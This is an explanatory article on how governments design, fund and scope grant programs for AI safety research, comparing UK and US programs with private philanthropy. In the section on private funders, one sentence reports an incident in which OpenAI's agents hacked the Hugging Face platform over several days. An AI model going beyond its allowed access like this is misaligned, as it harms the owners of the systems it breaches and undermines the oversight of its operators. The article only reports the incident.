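# Government Grant Programs for AI Safety Research: Design, Administration and Budgets

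## What a public grant program for AI safety research is

In a public grant program for AI safety research, a government pays people outside it to study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through failure, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Recipients are mostly university researchers, though nonprofit groups and companies sometimes qualify. One branch of research, alignment, aims to make systems act as their developers and users intend. Official documents also list interpretability (the study of how a trained model works internally), control (safeguards that hold even if the model is untrustworthy) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to make a system fail).

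Public grant programs for AI safety research are new, and small compared with overall science spending. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, awarded a little over £27 million in the first round of its Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025. By comparison, UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, has a research budget of £9.22 billion.

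### The SAFE AI Research Grants bill

One short bill in the US Congress does little more than list the decisions somebody must make before a grant program for AI safety research can exist. Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced it in October 2023 as H.R. 6088, with one co-sponsor, and again in December 2025 as H.R. 6402, with none. The current text, U.S. Congress' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), differs from the 2023 version by a few words and some punctuation.

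The bill would require the National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit body that advises the government, to establish a grant program for "safe AI models and safe AI research". The Academy would first consult industry, government, universities and technology companies, take public comments, and publish guiding principles for the program. Within a year of the bill becoming law, it would also have to send a detailed proposal to one House committee and one Senate committee, along with a budget for administering the program and a proposed request for an appropriation (money that Congress provides by law) tied to the number of grants.

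The proposal must start with a review of how existing AI models work, how far they already include "some version of safe AI", and how people assess their benefits and risks to society. The Academy must then identify the areas that need more research and give a timeline. It must also explain how it would invite applications, evaluate the recipients, and determine whether they had achieved what they promised.

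The one-year deadline applies only to the proposal. The bill sets no date for the guiding principles or the first grant, so a year after enactment Congress might have a plan and a cost estimate but no program. Because the bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, paying for a program would take another law.

That list includes most of the decisions any such program faces, some only implicitly. The bill does not define "safe AI", so the Academy would have to decide what counts. It also combines two aims that can diverge. A company's work on a safer product and a mathematician's work on a theorem about learning systems could both qualify, but they need different judges and different amounts of money. Tying the appropriation to the number of grants leaves open how large each grant should be. The phrase "promised outcomes" implies that applicants can promise outcomes, which is more realistic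 for building a tool than for basic research, where a well-run project may be worthwhile even if it fails. The bill also omits several practical matters, including who may apply, what legal form an award takes, who owns the results, and whether AI companies may add their own money.

Neither version has got past the first step. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the 2023 bill as defunct. The House referred the 2025 bill to its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day Kiley introduced it, and PolicySoup's page still placed it there in September 2026. The committee approved a batch of AI bills in June 2026, but Roll Call's report on them, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), does not mention H.R. 6402. The bill will lapse, as its predecessor did, unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

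### How the money travels

The bill was an authorization bill, so passing it would not by itself have given researchers any money. In the United States, an authorization is a law that creates an agency or program, defines its powers, and may set a ceiling on later spending. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend Treasury money for stated purposes, usually within a stated period. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, states that an authorization provides no funding by itself.

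The Constitution requires only the appropriation, since money can leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." The practice of passing separate laws to authorize and fund a program comes from the rules of Congress. The House adopted its rule in 1837, after members complained that policy arguments were delaying the spending bills, and the Senate followed in 1850. Because these are only internal rules, Congress can fund an activity it never authorized. It can also authorize a program and never fund it, so a newly announced research initiative may never receive any money.

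The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how much authorized and appropriated amounts can differ. CAISI is the federal office for AI testing and standards within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of the bills that the House committee approved in June 2026 would give the center its own statute and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet know the right figure. Roll Call noted that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which was the only one of the three amounts the center could spend.

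H.R. 6402 is an authorization that does not specify an amount. This is not a defect in itself, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, holds that a law giving an agency a task that costs money is enough authority for a later appropriation, as Saturno records. But the Academy is not an agency, so a federal department would probably have to receive the appropriation and pass it on, and the bill does not name one.

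Appropriations now tend to come as lump sums for broad purposes, so an agency usually has some freedom over how to divide its money and can start a safety program that no law mentions. AI Forge, a US program for university research on AI in national security, began with one sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan, as quoted in DARPA (2026), called for a technology development program in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, was to lead it in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine. A White House plan cannot appropriate money, so the agencies have to pay for such a program out of what Congress has already given them or ask for more.

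The agency then publishes a solicitation, or call, which invites proposals and sets the rules. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024) is typical. DARPA posted it on June 4, 2024, held an event for prospective applicants ten days later, and asked for short abstracts ahead of full proposals. The document also listed the federal regulations that would govern any price negotiation. After the deadline, reviewers or officials choose among the proposals and the agency negotiates the awards. The money normally goes to the researcher's institution, which hires the staff, buys the equipment and is accountable for how the money is spent.

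Sometimes an agency funds universities through another organization. In AI Forge, according to the outline that GovSignals hosts for applicants, university teams pitch projects and a Governing Council selects among them. Riverside Research, a nonprofit contractor, then negotiates a subcontract with each chosen university. The awards last twelve months, and at the end the teams demonstrate their results to the council. An intermediary can save an agency much paperwork, but it adds its own costs and another set of terms for a university's lawyers to review.

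### The legal form of an award

American law defines "grant" more narrowly than everyday usage, which applies the word to almost any public money for research. The form of an award affects how much freedom the researcher has.

Under the U.S. Code, an agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. If the main purpose is to support or stimulate an activity for a public purpose authorized by law, the agency must use a cooperative agreement when it expects "substantial involvement" in the work and a grant when it does not. The law also lets an agency use a procurement contract in other cases where it decides that one is appropriate.

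A government agency can fund AI safety work through a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot it is about to install leaks personal data signs a contract for a test. If it ​instead wants the whole field to develop better ways of finding such leaks, and will let a university team work independently, it awards a grant. If the agency's own scientists will help design the experiments during the project, the award is a cooperative agreement.

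According to a comparison chart that the University of Pittsburgh provides for its staff, the lead researcher on a grant or cooperative agreement conceives the work and can usually adjust its scope and budget. Under a contract, the sponsor conceives the work and changes are harder to make. This difference matters in a young field because a team may discover in its third month that a method for reading a model's internal states does not work. With a grant, the team can fairly easily try another method, while a contractor who has agreed to deliver the original one has to renegotiate.

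A fourth form is the other transaction, which DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, describes as a legally binding instrument other than a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Only agencies that Congress has authorized may use other transactions. The two sides write most of the terms themselves, including those on intellectual property, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* notes that the parties can be joint ventures, consortia or several agencies acting together. The main federal law on competition in contracting does not apply to research agreements of this type, although DAU advises officials to hold a competition wherever practicable. Organizations that avoid government work because of its rules, such as AI start-ups with no compliance department,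 may accept an agreement they have helped to write.

The Pentagon's commitments through other transaction agreements, for prototypes and production, rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). These agreements are mostly for weapons and equipment, so the figures are of little use for judging AI research. But the auditors' criticisms are relevant to it. Flexible terms can mean less oversight of a contractor's costs, and the department could not tell whether the agreements were working because it had no systematic record of how many prototypes had led to standard production contracts.

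A program's name is a poor guide to the legal form of its funding. The universities in AI Forge will hold subcontracts. The Alignment Project's administrators call its awards grants, but AISI's own alignment researchers may help shape a project and advise on it throughout. American officials would probably call that a cooperative agreement, though the American categories don't bind British bodies.

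### Grants and a government's own research

Governments also do AI safety research themselves, often with money from the same budget line that funds outside researchers. AISI both conducts and funds research. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertises priority access to the leading models when recruiting. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister responsible distinguished between the two activities (Narayan, 2026). He wrote that the institute was itself researching AI capabilities that could help a system evade human control, and was supporting research by others through the Alignment Project.

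Staff at a government institute who have access to an unreleased model can test it next week and tell a minister what they found. Grants take longer, but they spread money over many institutions and can fund a theorist or a cognitive scientist who would never join the civil service. A larger budget for an institute therefore does not necessarily mean more grants. In the committee dispute over CAISI's funding, for example, Obernolte also wanted to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, a proposal that concerned staff rather than grants.

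Other figures combine safety with other AI spending. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page puts the agency's AI investments at over $700 million a year, but that includes basic AI research, the use of AI in other sciences, and studies of its economic effects. The total is not comparable to the Alignment Project's £27 million, which covers one small part of the field. (The page's title follows an executive order of September 2026, under which NSF is adopting "super intelligence" in its communications, so anyone searching its site for AI programs will need both terms.)

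The £27 million needs care too, because it includes foreign and private money. The UK AI Security Institute's website for *The Alignment Project* lists supporters including public bodies from Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and several companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The money went to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, and individual grants could range from £50,000 to £1 million.

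AISI's other programs make smaller awards. Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project to researchers anywhere in the world, according to AISI, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund's total at £5 million. The Systemic AI Safety Grants fund research on what happens to hospitals, power grids and other systems once they use AI. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice to Cambridge researchers, advertised twelve-month seed grants of £200,000, and *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) counted 20 awards. NSF's *AI Forge* page describes AI Forge as a joint development with DARPA. The award sizes for AI Forge come from *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), published on a commercial grants website, and are less certain than the other figures.

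| Program | Country | Administrator | Launched | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | UK | AISI, with two public research funders | 2024 | About £4 million |
| Challenge Fund | UK | AISI | 2025 | £5 million |
| Alignment Project | UK, with international partners | AISI | 2025 | Over £27 million in the first round |
| AI Forge | US | DARPA and NSF, with CAISI | 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million per award |
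| SAFE AI Research Grants | US | National Academy of Sciences | Bill only | None named |

Three of the five rows depend on one British institute, AISI. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham disbanded AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and UK Research and Innovation to a new business and science department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. One peer, Lionel Tarassenko, objected that such a reorganization takes twelve months, or three generations of AI models. AISI expects to run more academic grant programs, but had already said that another like the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026.

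## Deciding what public money should pay for

Kiley's bill would require the National Academy of Sciences to identify the areas of AI safety that need more research. Some of those areas may not need public money, because a company or foundation may be about to pay for the work. An official planning a program therefore has to work out why the government should pay, and then write a definition that covers the projects that fit that reason.

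### Why companies may spend too little

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Published research comes close. Suppose a company spends $20 million finding out why its models sometimes mislead users, and publishes the answer. Its rivals can then fix the same fault at little expense. Because the company pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, it will tend to do less of this research than is worthwhile for society as a whole. If it kept the finding secret, its rivals' models would go on misleading people.

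A failure would also harm people who never bought the product. Unless the law makes the company pay for that harm, its managers have little financial reason to count it when they set a safety budget.

Neither point covers all safety work. Customers want a chatbot that doesn't invent facts or leak their files, so companies have a commercial reason to fix those faults. The case for public money is stronger where the payoff is distant or spread across the industry. DARPA and NSF argue similarly in their guide for AI Forge applicants that the problems of military and intelligence users "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so go underfunded. They hope companies will invest in these problems once university teams have reduced the risk.

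Researchers outside the companies can also publish findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Resolution, a nonprofit that began alignment research in 2026, gave this as one reason for not joining an AI company. If its work turns up only obstacles, its founders wrote, "it is easier to be loud from the outside." They also believe the companies' own safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. OpenAI accepts part of the argument. It writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organization can ensure that very capable AI is safe, and that OpenAI wants to support approaches people can pursue outside the leading labs.

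Private philanthropy can also fund work that is independent of companies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Staff at a private foundation have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

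### The case for leaving it to companies and philanthropists

Researchers outside AI companies have less access to models. Resolution's founders conceded that working inside a company would have solved several of their problems, including access to models, security, and a view of how the company trains its systems. The founders expect companies to keep some of their strongest models from wide release for long periods and to share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. A university group with an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 can't easily afford that security, so it may spend two years explaining a fault in a model that is no longer in use.

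The companies also have the computing power, and a government may get more safety by regulating how they use it than by awarding grants. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In the model, a regulator can make the company move some computing power from customers to safety. Doing this early helps most, because safety knowledge reduces every later risk. In one scenario, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. These numbers depend on assumed risks and an assumed starting share for safety of 5 percent, so they are not forecasts. Still, no grant program of the present size could buy as much computing power as the policy would move to safety.

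Philanthropists can also decide faster than governments. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million to help him set up an institute. When NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in February 2023, applicants had 88 days to the first deadline, and review began only after that. But speed depends more on procedure than on whether the money is public or private. The timetable on the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page implies a decision about eight to ten weeks after a researcher first applies to the Challenge Fund. Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, closed a call for AI safety proposals on May 17, 2026 and promised decisions that summer. It had announced no awards by November 1, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a nonprofit funding platform.

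Displacement is a harder problem. If a government pays for a project that a foundation would have funded, the foundation spends its money on something else, and the public in effect pays for that instead. It might be another safety project, but Coefficient Giving, for example, also funds global health and farm animal welfare.

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Resolution describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as today's primary alignment technique. The technique also helped turn language models into products people would pay for. A government that funds such work may be subsidizing companies and may speed up development of the systems it worries about. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, except when that research also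 advances capability.

These objections are stronger for some topics than for others. Testing a new model's behavior requires access to the model, while proving a theorem about learning systems mostly requires mathematical skill. Displacement depends on how much private money there is and who can get it.

### How much money private funders provide

Private funding has grown so fast that an argument from two years ago may no longer hold. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

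Manifund's survey covers thirteen funders. Its figures for 2026 are expectations, and many are guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
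| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million | Five of the seven |
| Sum | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion | |

The sums count some money twice because several of these funders give to one another. They also include policy work, training courses and community events, so the amount for research is smaller. The figure for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, depends on what is counted. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 covers two whole Coefficient Giving funds, which explains at least part of the difference from the foundation's own figure of $351 million.

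Pledges deserve more caution than grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to causes that include making society resilient to AI. By June 2026 the foundation was finalizing about $130 million in grants for that purpose, but by November it had not published a list of them, according to Manifund.

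The largest gap in any total for AI safety research is what AI companies spend on their own. Gan's 5 percent share is a modeling choice. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of the companies' publications by topic. This gives safety's share of what they publish, which could differ a great deal from its share of what they spend. Any world total therefore either omits the companies' spending or includes a guess at it.

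Public grants are small even compared with philanthropic funding. AISI's three programs total about £36 million over several years, including some private money. Coefficient Giving committed several times as much in one month.

### What public money still adds

Additionality means research that would not have happened without the public money. AISI makes it a condition of its Challenge Fund, asking for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding." Applicants will claim to meet this condition, and officials can do little to check this at the time. But they can look at which research private funders do and do not support.

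Private funders can now make large AI safety grants quickly. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to Resolution with a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. This grant to a single organization is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety, and it is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's entire first round.

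Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, heads Resolution. Two other founders came from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and more of that team are joining them. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he left for family reasons and that the institute was his favourite job to date. Resolution pays much more than universities and nonprofits usually do.

A foundation will now finance alignment research on a scale that no public program has attempted, and private money has drawn away people who ran the public program. But public money helped create something that the foundation later wanted to fund, so the foundation's spending doesn't prove that the state isn't needed. Resolution's founders say they joined forces partly because they had worked together while some were at AISI and others were at Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. Counting additionality project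 by project would leave out this contribution.

The grant also suggests that money is no longer the main constraint for established groups. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution's founders describe a shortage of experienced researchers and admit that their hiring may make it worse. They don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Government grants for the same senior researchers may mainly raise their pay. A government would add more by bringing in people from other fields, or by paying for the doctoral students and junior researchers whom Resolution doesn't intend to train.

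Access to private money is also uneven. The five largest funders in Manifund's survey account for nearly 90 percent of expected giving in 2026, and none of them takes general applications. They mostly find projects through their own research and contacts. Coefficient Giving has open calls, but mainly for training, events and new organizations. A computer scientist at a university unknown to these funders would have few places to apply for money to employ two doctoral students.

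Schmidt Sciences is the private funder whose grants look most like public ones. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a later award of $300,000 to a University of Washington researcher. The foundation's 2026 call was open to universities worldwide and offered grants of up to $1 million, with $1 million to $5 million or more for ambitious projects. If a public program displaces another funder's money, it is likely to be Schmidt Sciences', but Manifund expects the foundation to spend only about $20 million on AI safety in 2026.

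Applications to the Alignment Project provide some direct evidence of unmet demand. Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries, found about 100 very promising, and was £13 million to £17 million short of the money to fund them. More partners then joined, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards. So perhaps 40 promising projects missed out, although some may have found money elsewhere, and philanthropic giving has risen sharply since.

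On this evidence, the weakest use of public money would be a grant to an established nonprofit that Coefficient Giving already wants to expand. Open calls for university researchers, especially newcomers, are much more likely to fund work that would not happen otherwise.

### How four programs define their scope

A program's definition decides whether its money reaches those people. Four programs have drawn the boundary in quite different places.

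NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation. It sought systems in which "safety is ensured with high levels of confidence" and required applicants to state precisely what safety meant for their system and how they would test it. It excluded projects that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. It also excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", meaning anyone who attacks a system on purpose.

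The Alignment Project defines its scope by the source of the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for ways to reduce risks "from misaligned AI systems". It asks how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, "even when they may attempt to carry out such actions", and how to design systems that don't attempt them "in the first place". The institute divides these into questions for particular disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and also invites projects on problems it has not listed. Applicants can include mathematicians with no background in AI. A study of criminals using an obedient chatbot would probably fall outside the scope, because the danger comes from the user.

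AISI's systemic safety grants instead aimed to "increase societal resilience to AI-related risks", and one objective was to investigate how AI systems interact with "broader social, economic, and technical environments". The institute's public summary lists no exclusions. Almost any study of AI in a hospital, a bank or an energy network could qualify, but mathematical work with no real-world setting would be hard to fit within these aims.

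AI Forge lists five challenges in each of three areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. They include explaining the behavior of AI agents, recording where a system's components came from, and measuring resistance to attack. Applicants must address needs "unique to national security", a condition that none of the other three programs has. DARPA and NSF plan to revise the list every six months.

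Some of the AI Forge challenges assume answers to questions that a safety researcher might want to ask. One concerns systems that keep learning after release, and the guide's position is that their operational benefits outweigh the risks, so a proposal to study whether the military should use such systems at all would be a poor fit. Another challenge covers evaluating AI for scientific discovery, but its stated aim is also to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out research, which makes it partly capability work inside a safety program.

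Five invented projects show how much the wording matters. The verdicts are inferences from the published definitions, and an official might decide differently.

| Project | NSF's 2023 program | Alignment Project | Systemic safety grants | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that a learning system stays safe under stated conditions | Yes | Yes, if the risk is misalignment | Unlikely | If it serves a listed challenge |
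| Protection against someone who tampers with training data | Expressly excluded | Doubtful | Only as part of a study of a wider system | Yes |
| The effect on a power grid when every supplier uses the same AI | Doubtful | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| A scan-reading model that makes fewer mistakes because it is more accurate | Expressly excluded | No | Doubtful | No |
| An economist's theory of how to give AI agents reasons to be honest | Doubtful | Yes | Unlikely | Doubtful |

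No project qualifies for all four programs. That is reasonable if different programs cover different ground, but a country with only one program will leave large areas unfunded. The second row shows the clearest difference. In 2023, NSF refused to fund work on deliberate attacks through this program, and in 2026 it is helping to run a program that devotes a third of its challenges to them.

### Relabeling and the cost of changing topic

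Relabeling means renaming existing work to fit a funding call. A group that has spent ten years on image recognition in bad weather might add "safety" to the title of its next proposal and change little else. Older work on reliability can be just what a safety program needs, so this isn't always dishonest. But the group might have done the research anyway with other money, in which case the government's figure for safety spending rises while the amount of safety research stays the same.

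Loose definitions make it easy to present ordinary machine learning research as safety work. NSF's 2023 list of what could count as safety included robustness and reliability under uncertainty, both established topics in machine learning long before the program existed. NSF tried to address this problem with exclusions that forced applicants to explain why a project was about safety and not just better performance. But that distinction is hard to enforce, because a model that makes fewer errors is often safer.

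A narrow definition has other drawbacks. It can exclude ideas that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the call, and in AI a list of problems may go out of date before the first grant ends. It also favors people who already know the field's vocabulary. Many of them already have access to private funders, so a narrow call can keep out relabeled work and still have low additionality. A skilled writer can also still get around the definition by using the right terms.

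Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals that don't match any question listed in its call, but reviewers consider whether they engage with "the intention behind the scientific questions". For its larger awards, the foundation gives priority to projects that are "demonstrably a primary focus" for the lead researcher, which makes it harder to add a safety project to an unchanged research program. It also warns that proposals tend to fail if they don't explain what the project's success would lead to. A public program could adopt all three ideas, though judging intention requires reviewers who know the field well.

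Relabeling is tempting partly because a real change of topic is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topics. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research both through open competitions and through calls on specific topics, and compared scientists' earlier work with the topics of these calls. He found that it takes a substantial amount of funding to move a scientist to even a marginally different topic.

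Medical researchers may be an extreme case, because changing topic can mean new equipment, new samples and new permissions. A theorist who moves into alignment needs much less, but still gives up some expertise and reputation from the old field and publishes little while learning the new one. A one-year seed grant of £200,000, as in the systemic safety program, is modest compensation for those losses. NSF's program offered up to $1.5 million over as long as four years, which gives a newcomer more reason to make a lasting change.

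A call that pays the same for existing work under a new title as for a real change of direction will attract more retitled work. Officials who want newcomers can offer longer awards or look for researchers whose work is already close to an alignment problem. Myers also found that scientists who pursued targeted calls tended to be more productive, and he concluded that this might more than make up for the extra cost of changing their direction.

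## Choosing between project grants, managed programs, new institutes and prizes

About £5 million could fund eleven university projects of the Alignment Project's average size, support a small laboratory for a year or two, or be held as a prize until somebody solves a stated problem. These arrangements differ mostly in who chooses the problem and who can stop the work when it goes badly.

### Who picks the problem and who can stop the work

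With an investigator-led project grant, the researcher picks the problem, and the agency seldom stops the work early for poor scientific progress. The agency's main power is to refuse renewal when the grant ends.

In a managed program, a program manager sets a goal, picks teams to work on parts of it, and can move money between them. DARPA works this way. Some funders instead choose a scientist they trust, fund their work for many years, and let them decide what to work on.

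A focused research organization is a temporary laboratory with full-time staff that builds one tool or dataset for a whole field. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in 2020. In an interview published with the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork*, they compared these organizations to start-ups that produce public goods. A prize needs even less supervision because the sponsor only describes the problem and pays whoever solves it.

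| Form of support | Who picks the problem | Who can stop the work | Usual length | Research it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The researcher, within the call | The agency, mostly at renewal | One to five years | Questions on which many people might have the best idea |
| Managed program | The program manager | The program manager, at almost any time | Three to five years | One goal that needs several kinds of team |
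| Long-term funding of a person | The researcher, who may change it | The funder, at reviews years apart | Five years or more | Exploration with no clear endpoint |
| Focused research organization | The founders, in agreement with the funder | The funder, at milestones | About five years | A tool or dataset too large for a university group |
| Prize | The sponsor | Each contestant | Until somebody wins or the deadline passes | Results that are hard to get and easy to check |

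When researchers choose their own topics, few may choose a neglected one. The Federation of American Scientists examined a random sample of NSF's AI awards from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the money went to "trustworthy AI". Robustness got about 6 percent and interpretability about 2 percent. Those years precede most of the current interest in AI safety, so the shares may have risen since. But an agency that wants a lot of interpretability research probably has to request it specifically.

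### Funding people instead of projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it was almost certain to fail. He took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research that followed from it.

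*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines whether a different kind of funding would produce more risky research. It studies the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit that supports "people, not projects". The institute typically appoints a scientist for five years and renews the appointment at least once. Its investigators can abandon an idea that isn't working, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. The standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and the panels that decide on renewal are not very forgiving of failure.

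Because the institute appoints exceptional scientists, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still had to find most of their money elsewhere, mainly from the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before the appointments, and measured how each person's output changed over time.

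In one study's preferred estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and output of papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The appointed scientists also took up newer topics and moved further from their own earlier work.

They also had more flops, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, and that the institute hadn't simply picked people who were about to succeed anyway. That argument seems weak because total output rose by 39 percent, so the proportion of flops would have stayed roughly the same (though the two estimates come from different methods). The change in topics is better evidence that the scientists were exploring.

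Howard Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, which complicates the comparison. Per dollar, they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The institute's judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The economists doubt that the program could easily expand, since it accepts only scientists of exceptional promise.

The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. In AI safety, a theorist working on what any learning system can guarantee may be able to wait that long, but somebody studying the faults of current chatbots can't. The institute looks for people who have already had a major success independent of their mentors. Few university scientists in alignment research have that record, and Coefficient Giving is already looking for them.

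The institute dropped about 15 percent of its scientists at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second, but a scientist's achievements predicted renewal only at the second review. Without matching the institute's budgets, a safety program could similarly use its first review to check that a team is trying something worthwhile and wait until the second to judge results.

### Small first grants, and speed

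There is better evidence on grants to small energy companies, because the US Department of Energy chose recipients in a way that came close to an experiment. Officials ranked the applicants and mostly funded those at the top. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so if they later perform differently, the grant is the likely reason. In her 2019 report for the Department of Energy, Sabrina Howell applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to rankings from 1995 to 2013.

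*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported a rise from 10 to 19 percent. Patents, weighted by citations, rose by at least 30 percent, according to the National Academies. The companies that had the most trouble raising money gained the most.

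The first grант was small: Howell puts it at $150,000, to pay for early testing. A year later, winners could apply for $1 million to demonstrate the technology, but she found that this larger grant had almost no measurable effect beyond a small rise in patents. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of her own work, partly explains this by noting that nearly 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for the second round, and those that did tended to be the weaker companies.

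Few AI safety researchers want patents or venture capital, so the size of these effects is of little use to a safety program, but the pattern behind them is more useful. A first grant helps most when the recipient has no other source of funding, which supports the case for funding newcomers. The best teams from a seed round may never apply for more public money, because a foundation has already hired or funded them. An agency that reserves most of its budget for follow-on awards could end up choosing among the teams that foundations passed over.

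Evidence on managed programs is thinner. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 companies that ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's counterpart to DARPA, funded in 2010. These companies patented more than every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than rejected applicants, but no better than similar clean-energy start-ups. The sample is small, and the comparison can't separate the effect of an active program manager from the effect of the money.

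Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research, began in April 2020 with an application that took less than half an hour and a promise of decisions within 48 hours. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, by its organizers Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021), reports that 64 percent of surveyed recipients said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant. Recipients had a reason to say so, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, speed matters in AI safety as it did in the pandemic, because an answer that comes a year late is worth much less. Fast Grants mostly funded established scientists who already had laboratories, and its approach would probably work less well for newcomers to a field, who are harder to judge quickly.

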